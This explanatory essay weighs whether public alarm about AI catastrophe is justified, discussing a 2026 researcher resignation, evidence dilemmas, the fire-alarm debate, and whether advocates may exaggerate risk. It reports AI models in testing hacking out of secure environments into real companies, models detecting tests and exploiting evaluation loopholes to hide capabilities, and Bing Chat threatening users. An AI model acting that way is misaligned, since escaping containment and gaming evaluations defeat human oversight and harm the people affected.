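# Is Alarm About Advanced AI Justified or Harmful? The Case of AI-Risk Advocates and the Case of Skeptics

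## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Some people who study and build artificial intelligence warn that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They argue that the public and governments need to hear this before anyone can prove it. Others reply that such warnings overstate what the technology can do and are themselves harmful. The two sides also disagree about how much evidence a public warning needs and how it affects the people who hear it.

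### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In posts on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and "self-improving" systems build their own successors. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

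*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon had a different complaint against each company. He said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

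Resignations of this kind had happened before, but the response from colleagues who stayed was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks cited incidents that summer in which models being tested at more than one developer had hacked their way out of secure environments and into real companies.

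Coxon's thread drew 142 million views on X within two days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, and members of Congress from both parties responded to it, as did critics. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who say their product could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepted that the insiders were sincere but dismissed their claims as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Seymour was questioning the insiders' motives and Marcus their accuracy, so evidence for one criticism does little to support the other.

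### Earlier alarms

More senior people had been making Coxon's argument for years.

- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. Researchers who study the harms AI already does objected that the letter favored speculative risks over real ones.
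- **May 2023.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in order to speak freely about the danger. In the same month the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- **May 2024.** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Leike's post, which complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
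- **September 2025.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title is its thesis about superintelligence.
- **February 2026.** Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team with the warning that "the world is in peril". The post reached roughly a million views.
- **July 2026.** More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

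These alarms differ considerably in strength. The pause letter called for a delay and gave no probability of catastrophe. Hubinger gave a probability that leaves survival much more likely than not. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of catastrophe. An objection that refutes their book may therefore not apply to the letter.

The size of an audience is also little guide to the merits of an argument. Lichtenberg attributes Coxon's reach largely to timing, since many Americans had already turned against the industry's data centers by September 2026. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 142 million views are no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

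### Hype, alarm and expectation-setting

Both sides use the word "hype" as an accusation, often without defining it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition works well for products on sale, which a buyer can test, but it is too strict for forecasts, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. The prediction that AI will stay harmless and the prediction that it will kill everyone would both count as hype.

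To cover forecasts, hype can be defined as a claim about a technology's power, speed or effects, hopeful or fearful, that goes beyond what the evidence supports. By this definition, "AI could cause extinction" needs less support than "AI will". Coxon's thread contains claims of both sorts. His report of what people in the labs believe is testimony, and two colleagues backed it under their own names. He also wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), that there will soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". The summer's break-outs give some support to the part about hacking, but they don't support "anything" or "overnight", so the charge of hype is stronger there.

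Alarm is public warning of severe harm that aims to prompt action. It is one form of expectation-setting, which means telling the public or governments what to expect of a technology so that they act on it now. A chief executive who promises cures for cancer sets expectations, and so does a columnist who assures readers that little will change. Expectation-setting may be accurate or exaggerated. The two sides dispute whether a given alarm is exaggerated, and calling it "alarm" or "hype" does not settle that question.

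Forecasts about AI are also hard to check. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, coins the term "deep hype" for promises so distant and vague that nobody can verify them now, which lets them hold attention and investment for years. Coxon and Hubinger did give dates, but humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Hubinger's estimate, because a chance of extinction somewhat above 10% still makes survival the more likely outcome.

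### Three acts that critics run together

A person can warn of more than anyone has proved, warn of more than they believe, or give a warning that happens to make them richer. People arguing about alarm often shift from one of these claims to another, although each needs its own evidence.

Coxon and Hubinger claimed more than they could prove. Even the journalists at Axios, who thought it reckless not to take the insiders seriously, called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". No one can prove an extinction in advance, so a lack of proof is not in itself a fault, though a lack of argument can be. The campaign writer Ioan Marc Jones complained that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would, and Marcus noted that Coxon had not made his argument explicit. These criticisms of the thread seem fair. But in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones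 (2026) also lists loss of control among the fears that have never come to pass. That is hard to reconcile with models breaking out of their test environments the same summer, though those incidents were nowhere near the scale Coxon fears.

Warning of more danger than one believes exists is deceptive, but there is little sign of that in this episode. According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press, which would mean their public statements understate their concern. The worry also predates the current AI boom. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about loss of control over advanced AI. None of this makes the belief correct. Marcus accepts that the fear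 is sincere but asks why expertise in training models should give anyone insight into how a war between humans and machines would go.

Financial motives are harder to judge. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested and had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" its valuation, but he still owns equity in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks remained at Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If talk of doom attracts investors, employees in their position may well benefit from it, although publicly admitting that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is an unlikely way to attract investment. A financial stake is a reason to check a warning, but it does not show that the warning is false.

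### How talk about the future acts on the present

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of forecasts, whether or not the forecasts come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at how people use the future now to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty". Harro van Lente, who helped to found the field in the 1990s, treats a technological promise as a kind of tacit contract that can attract attention, guide effort and make actions seem legitimate. Van Lente later co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006) with Borup, Brown and colleagues. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes the central finding of that work: promising a technology brings in the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Borup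 and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a repeating cycle in which someone offers a vague picture of a possible world, others turn it into requirements for specific functions, and the requirements justify a protected space with funding and a research project. As the cycle repeats, the gap between the promise and the work may narrow.

It may also fail to narrow. Brown and Michael write that the past is "littered with failed futures", and expectations that have mobilized a whole field can collapse suddenly. Borup and Konrad count threats and risks among expectations, though they note that promise motivates most fields of science and technology more than fear does. A warning that superintelligence is near may send money and recruits to the companies racing to build it, and so bring the danger closer. It may instead persuade governments to restrain those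 companies, and so help prevent the future it describes. The sociology establishes that such statements have effects, but it cannot show which effect a particular alarm will have or whether the alarm is true.

### The parties

AI-risk advocates hold that advanced AI carries a serious chance of catastrophe and that society should hear the warning and prepare now. Most of them are concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many state a probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe, which the field calls p(doom). They disagree about how to respond. Hubinger and Marks continue to work at a company that builds the technology. Coxon left the industry and urged other researchers to consider whether to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence.

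Skeptics, who think the warnings are overstated or harmful, fall into three groups. The first, which includes Seymour and Jones, focuses on the harm AI does to people today, from biased decisions to copyright theft, and sees talk of extinction as a distraction. Some in this group call such talk criti-hype, the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into fears. The second group follows the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that is powerful and general-purpose, like electricity, with effects that spread slowly and stay under human control. The third group, which includes the investor Marc Andreessen, opposes AI regulation and fears that alarm will slow down something immensely valuable. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd interprets Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*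 to mean that hesitation itself causes preventable suffering and death.

The dispute between advocates and present-harms critics is the oldest of these and the best documented. Bristow and colleagues trace it to different estimates of one probability. Advocates generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while their critics think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. This disagreement explains much of their mutual suspicion. People who think the risk is negligible see money spent on it as taken from the victims of biased algorithms, and those who talk about it seem self-interested to them. Fixing only today's algorithms seems futile to people who think the risk is large. Bristow and colleagues also find considerable common ground, since both groups distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility and support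 robust regulation and many of the same policies.

The skeptics reject the alarm but agree on little else. Andreessen expects AI to transform the human condition, a claim that present-harms critics regard as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor fall in between, expecting large effects but over decades. The skeptics are more sharply divided on regulation, since many present-harms critics want binding rules on the companies, while Andreessen's camp sees such rules as the main danger. Belsunces Gonçalves even treats Andreessen's free-market program and longtermism, the moral view behind much concern about extinction, as parts of a single effort to put private companies beyond democratic control.

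Some skeptics fit none of these groups neatly. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, but the companies that alarmed Coxon alarmed him too. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that agents with hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time can do enormous damage without being superintelligent. He called on the companies to stop racing to make agents more powerful and suggested that it might be time for Congress to act.

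## The case for raising the alarm before there is proof

Hubinger and Yudkowsky give very different odds of catastrophe, but both want the public to hear about the danger now. They can agree on this because the advocates' case for early warning rests more on timing than on any particular probability. In steps, it runs:

1. Laws, institutions and safety research take years to build.
2. AI capability can grow faster than that.
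3. Conclusive evidence of the worst harms may arrive only with the harms.
4. Governments act only on what the public and experts treat as urgent.
5. Warnings therefore have to come before proof.

### Slow laws and fast models

Few people on either side dispute that legislation is slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe similar delays in the first AI laws. As of February 2025, a Brazilian bill from 2023 had passed only the senate, and a Canadian one from 2022 had failed in committee. The European Union had passed its AI Act in March 2024 but was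 still working out the detailed codes of practice. President Biden had moved faster by issuing an executive order in October 2023, but President Trump overturned it in January 2025.

Safety research has no timetable. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or explain why a system produces a particular output. But starting early on such problems can waste effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a research program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It concedes that research on future problems may yield safeguards that later prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

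The claim about speed is only that capability *can* outrun institutions. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically as AI systems speed up AI research. "AI 2027" dramatized the last of these scenarios. Bengio and colleagues also reported in February 2026 that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

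Narayanan and Kapoor would object that new capabilities take time to have an impact, because businesses and governments adopt technology slowly. This is a good reply to forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one to harms that begin inside a laboratory. The models that broke into real companies in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, so no customer had to adopt them first.

More awkwardly for advocates, fast progress makes it harder to know what an early law should contain. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make the thresholds less effective. Faster change therefore strengthens the case for starting early but also makes an early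 rule more likely to have the wrong target.

Casper and colleagues try to escape this by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks may justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to introduce process rules at once, because those rules produce information. If a government sets the threshold for registering a model badly, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider a practically negligible burden compared with the risks of AI. Andreessen's camp would reject that comparison because it doubts the risks. But the burden may still be small, because the largest developers had already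 publicly committed to some of the more demanding practices, such as risk assessments.

### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the governments' review, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or unnecessary measures. Waiting for stronger evidence could help them avoid badly aimed rules, but it may leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in capability could even make it impossible to reduce the harm. The 2026 edition gives a stronger warning about early action, which it says can entrench ineffective measures or do damage of its own.

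Advocates who cite only the danger of waiting therefore present half of the dilemma. Neither edition advises governments on whether to favor early action or waiting. Skeptics were also involved in presenting the idea. Kapoor was one of the writers of the 2026 edition and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, although the text does not necessarily represent each contributor's views.

Evidence about the dangers of AI is likely to come late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape detection before release. Even when models don't game the tests, the results are poor predictors of behavior in real use. Developers also withhold much of what they know about their training data and safety problems. Finally, investigators can learn about AI-assisted fraud by counting past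 cases, but there would be no past cases of human extinction to learn from.

Casper and colleagues compare this with engineering disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings about the tenth. The example only partly supports the advocates. It shows that a good record can create false confidence, but also that people discounted warning signs before the disaster. The break-outs of summer 2026 were signs of this kind, since they did real harm on a small scale. The claim that evidence will come late therefore holds for conclusive evidence of the worst outcomes, but the public will learn something before then.

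Casper and colleagues also argue that a demand for evidence can be a way to delay action. They print three calls for more evidence before anyone acts, leave out the sources, and invite the reader to guess which concern AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

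The comparison with tobacco is limited because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was disputing it, whereas skeptics of AI catastrophe are asking for evidence that nobody yet has. A call for proof can be a tactic, but readers can't tell from its wording whether it is. Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single camp, but they also offer some more direct grounds for suspicion. Five of the seventeen people who signed a 2024 article asking for a "high evidentiary standard" had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose, and one of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta.

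Their better argument is that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the choices that led to it. Lawyers routinely advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff may later use the documents in court. If companies hold the evidence of danger, and governments require no disclosure until they have that evidence, companies may never have to disclose it.

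Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures for producing evidence, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes similar measures, including public transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* instead addresses severe risks now if waiting is not viable, and defers others until more is known about the relevant capabilities.

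Even a legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd could vote for all fifteen measures, which weakens the argument that late evidence justifies public alarm. Yet in February 2025 Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one of the fifteen in place, a government institute for AI safety. Bengio and colleagues report that several jurisdictions have since begun to require disclosure and incident reports. Advocates attribute the slow start to a lack of urgency.

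### Smoke in the room

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is the best-known account of why people fail to treat AI as urgent. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked eight groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time.

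Yudkowsky attributes the result to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who appear calm for the same reason. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so they can all leave without losing face. It has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

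Advanced AI, in his view, will never have such an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is approaching. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Anyone can say the same about the next achievement. The public also cannot rely on experts to recognize when advanced AI is near. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped to build the first airplane. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

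Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts of a distant AGI rested on any real model of progress. At a conference, after a panel of leading researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were sure AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that people who wait for a clear sign will still be waiting when AGI arrives. To examine their hesitation, he suggested that they imagine everyone agreed on a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date and on the right response to it. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation comes from what others might think and has little to do with uncertainty about AI.

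One of his forecasts has held up well. He imagined late skeptics pointing out that no AI could yet write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Models now do both, and experts still disagree about what that means. Another forecast has held up less well. He expected the heads of major AI groups to go on dismissing fears of extinction, out of embarrassment, until very near the end, but in 2023 three of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

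The essay also supports public alarm less directly than advocates sometimes assume. Yudkowsky was urging researchers and donors to start working on alignment without waiting for permission. He expected any general panic to come by coincidence and be "based on terrible reasoning". By that standard, the enormous audience for Coxon's thread doesn't indicate that AGI is near or guarantee a sensible response.

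Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond Fire Alarms*, accepted that people play down their fears around others but denied that they need a fire alarm to overcome this. Alarms often fail to make people leave even when there is a fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting among calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

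According to Grace, concern usually builds gradually. Someone asks whether the others can smell something, a second person agrees, and a third goes to look. She thinks societies do this too. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and investigated it, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis. That finding seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also started with a few people and grew, leading to the Asilomar conference on its risks, although other scientists objected throughout.

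Grace also questioned how the experiment had been interpreted. Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was steam or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas". They may have been hiding their fear from themselves, but a group may also have good reason to be calmer than one person, because it has more observations to go on. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, people who heard a stranger having a seizure were slower to help if they believed that others had heard it too. A wish to look brave does not easily explain this, because nobody could see how they reacted.

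Her most damaging point is that the argument from embarrassment applies to almost anything. She applied it to soil loss, nanotechnology, the chemicals in paint and the conspiracy theory that Democratic elites drink children's blood. Embarrassment may suppress concern about all of these, but that isn't evidence that any of them is dangerous. An advocate who uses Yudkowsky's essay still needs separate grounds for thinking that AI is dangerous.

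A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that Grace has conceded most of what his argument needs. If clear alarms are rare for every kind of danger, societies may often react too late, and Grace admits that gradual escalation does not obviously look adequate for AI. She disagrees with him mainly about what to do. She advises people to keep reading the evidence while correcting for a bias toward calm, and to remember that people build fire alarms. Researchers could choose measurable thresholds in advance and persuade authorities to agree on a response before anyone feels foolish about reacting.

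Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some of these frameworks commit a company to particular precautions once a model reaches a stated level of capability. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that such early warning systems may reduce the evidence dilemma. However, they depend on tests, and a model that recognizes a test may not show the capabilities that would trigger the precautions.

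All this makes it hard to argue that governments act *only* on what people treat as urgent, unless a report from a scientific academy counts as urgency. The weaker claim that urgency helps has more support. After Coxon's thread, Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. But Axios also reported that Washington was already rattled by an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involving OpenAI's models. The thread and the incident probably reinforced each other, and nobody can say how much effect either would have had alone.

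### What lab staff can see

Advocates also have reason to take alarm seriously when it comes from inside the companies, because employees may be reacting to something real that the public has not yet seen. Axios notes that the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. Bengio and colleagues confirm that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those available to outsiders.

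Yudkowsky argues from history that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, while everyone else tends to judge it by their own, more ordinary knowledge. When Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, people outside the project probably still thought nuclear energy was decades away.

Yet his examples also count against trusting insiders about dates. Wright and Fermi were as well informed as anyone alive, and both were badly wrong. They erred by expecting too little, which doesn't support the skeptics, but Yudkowsky drew the general lesson that people can rarely predict timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. Coxon wrote about the years to 2030 and Hubinger about the next decade. Knowing about developments a few months before the public helps insiders judge what the next models can do much more than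 it helps them forecast that far ahead.

Insiders may also influence one another. Axios describes lab employees who watch AI improve all day, then spend their nights and weekends discussing with other enthusiasts whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Grace suggests that once a few worried people find each other, their approval can outweigh outsiders' ridicule and make concern easier to express. In such a company, unlike in the smoke-filled room, the pressure might be on the people who feel calm to keep quiet. Marks observes that senior employees are more concerned, which may be because they know more or because they have spent longer among worried colleagues.

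Outsiders cannot directly decide between these explanations, but some kinds of testimony are easier to check than others. Coxon told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An inspector with access to a company's records could find out whether it had skipped particular safety tests, but could not confirm that superintelligence is a few years away. Employees' private knowledge is therefore a stronger argument for letting independent evaluators into the labs, and for protecting employees who talk to them, than for accepting an employee's forecast.

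### From early warning to public alarm

If laws are slow, AI can move fast and conclusive evidence comes late, then preparation has to start before there is proof. But this alone doesn't show that the *public* must be alarmed, because scientists could take their concerns to officials and academies, as they did over the ozone layer, without going to broadcasters.

Advocates can reply that people tried quieter warnings about AI for years. According to Axios, many people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been giving its reporters similar warnings long before September 2026. Coxon's thread contained little new information, but its tone and timing drew a strong reaction, and members of Congress responded within two days. This is fairly good evidence that more forceful warnings get more attention. But when a warning succeeds because of its tone, the next person is tempted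 to choose a stronger one.

The five steps support telling people early that AI could cause a catastrophe, and saying how uncertain this is, but they do not justify overstating the risk by saying that it will. If anything, accuracy matters more when evidence comes late, because people who cannot check a warning have to rely on the honesty of the person who gives it. An argument for deliberate overstatement would need the further premise that people respond only to claims stronger than the truth.

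The argument also gives advocates no point at which to stop. If the absence of proof never counts against a warning, an advocate could repeat it every year whatever happened. Grace recommends that people state in advance what would make them act, so that they notice if their standards slip. An advocate could likewise state which developments over the next two years would raise or lower their concern, and outsiders could then hold them to it.

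An alarm can also be badly timed if it frightens people before they have anything useful to do. After a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety insiders condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested the violence may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition. Protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if all their rivals do, attract a limited number of people and leave much of the anger without a political outlet. But one attack is weak evidence for a general rule, and a movement can hardly recruit a coalition without first explaining its purpose.

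## Whether advocates may exaggerate

An advocate who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could tell the public that the chance is 20%. The argument for doing so is that people give too little weight to dangers that are slow, abstract or unprecedented, so an accurate warning leaves them less worried than they should be. On this view, if a warning is meant to give people a true picture of the danger, the advocate should say whatever produces that picture, even if it is false.

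### An audience that halves what it hears

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker puts the risk at 10% and the audience halves whatever figure it hears. If the speaker says 10%, listeners will believe 5%. If the speaker says 20%, they will believe 10%, which is the speaker's real estimate. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can add that the stakes are enormous. If the extra five points of concern produced a law that prevented extinction, one untrue number would matter little by comparison. Insisting on the honest figure would then look like putting a clear conscience ahead of other people's lives. The argument supports only enough exaggeration to correct the audience's error, so it would not justify saying 50%.

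But the correction works only while the audience keeps halving. Once listeners learn that advocates double their numbers, they will halve them a second time, and a claim of 20% will leave them at 5% again. The speaker can say 40% until listeners start to halve a third time, and can then say 80%, but the next doubling would be 160%, which is impossible. A speaker who believes 50% has to say 100% at the first step and can't go higher after that.

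As both speakers approach the top of the scale, listeners can no longer tell them apart. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik found a similar pattern in a formal model of a speaker who faces some penalty for lying. Speakers in the model almost always overstate, and those with different information send the same highest messages.

Exaggeration also harms honest speakers. If an audience has learned to divide stated probabilities by eight, it will take an honest estimate of 10% to mean 1.25%. The original calculation left out this harm because it covered only one speaker making one statement.

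Some people in a real audience will not recognize the exaggeration, and this gives the exaggerator a better argument. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) modeled a speaker who wants listeners to respond more strongly than they would if they knew the truth. Their main example was a financial analyst who recommends stocks too warmly. Sophisticated investors work out what the analyst thinks, while credulous ones take the recommendation literally. Similarly, if half the public correctly reads "20%" as 10% and the other half believes it, the average belief is 15%. Kartik and colleagues showed that such a speaker can get exactly the average response they want, even though the sophisticated listeners learn the truth.

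Exaggeration can therefore be stable and effective. But it works by deceiving the credulous half of the audience, who come to believe the risk is twice as large as the speaker thinks it is. An advocate who relies on them can no longer claim to be making the audience's beliefs more accurate.

Economists have found a similar tension in climate policy. In *Information manipulation and climate agreements*, Hong and Zhao (2014) modeled countries deciding whether to join an environmental agreement. In their model, exaggerating the damage from climate change brings in more countries after the fact, which raises global welfare. Judged in advance, however, the effect on participation and welfare could be positive or negative. The economist Jayson Lusk asked in *Information manipulation a good idea?* how anyone would know that an exaggeration had produced the right amount of concern, and how the public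 would respond to the next campaign once it learned of the exaggeration.

The audience may stop listening before anyone has exaggerated. In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) considered an expert who wants the best for everyone and a population whose activities, such as burning fuel, do shared damage. Each person weighs only their own part of the damage, while the expert weighs all of it and so wants people to cut back further than their own interests suggest. When this gap is large enough, people realize that the expert would have a reason to exaggerate whatever the truth was, and they ignore the warning. In the simplest version of the model, this always happens if the number of people is at least the ratio of the worst possible damage to the mildest, so fifty people are enough if the worst case is fifty times as bad as the mildest.

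Colo and Pommey think that climate scientists tell the truth and that people ignore them anyway. In the model, exaggerated warnings fail too, because listeners disregard every message. So the model doesn't support exaggerating on the grounds that honesty hasn't earned the scientists any trust.

The model fits AI only in part. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. If the risk could be anything from 0.1% to 90%, the worst case is 900 times the mildest, and the number of companies is far below 900. A credible warning to the companies is therefore possible, but not guaranteed. The model also assumes that nobody can check what the expert says. Vosooghi and Caparrós's *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* studies a climate panel whose information countries can verify, and finds that above a certain threshold the panel's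 best strategy is to reveal everything it has. AI advocates have some verifiable evidence, such as the break-outs of summer 2026, but their estimates of the probability of extinction are much harder to check.

### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists argued about this long before AI researchers did. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that he and his colleagues had to tell the whole truth as scientists, including every caveat, but as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and a great deal of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simple, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find a balance "between being effective and being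 honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Critics repeatedly quoted the passage without its last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the newsletter that even Simon's corrected quotation misrepresented him, because it was still out of context. He wrote that he had been expressing disdain for soundbites and had actively campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means.

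The missing sentence matters because it makes Schneider seem to be describing a pressure he hoped to resist, rather than recommending scary scenarios. Still, hoping to be both effective and honest doesn't settle what a scientist should do when the two conflict, and "we have to" is an odd way to introduce a practice one deplores. His critics treated him unfairly, but the full quotation is still ambiguous.

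Schneider's 1996 reply is more useful than the interview because it gives practical advice. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He also wanted scientists who offer a probability to explain its basis and say whether it is objective or subjective. In his view, "what can happen" and "what are the odds" were scientific questions, but "what to do" was a choice about values, and scientists should tell their audiences so.

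A good comparison might even help with the audience that halves what it hears. Instead of saying 20%, an advocate who believes the risk is 10% could point out that 10% is more than half the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette. People who dismiss "10%" may take the comparison more seriously. It wouldn't work on everyone, but it is accurate, so listeners who looked into it would have no reason to feel cheated.

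Schneider also suggested that scientists back up their short statements with articles and books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. Most people never read the longer version, so this remedy is limited, but it gives journalists and opponents something to check.

### The advocates' complaint about understatement

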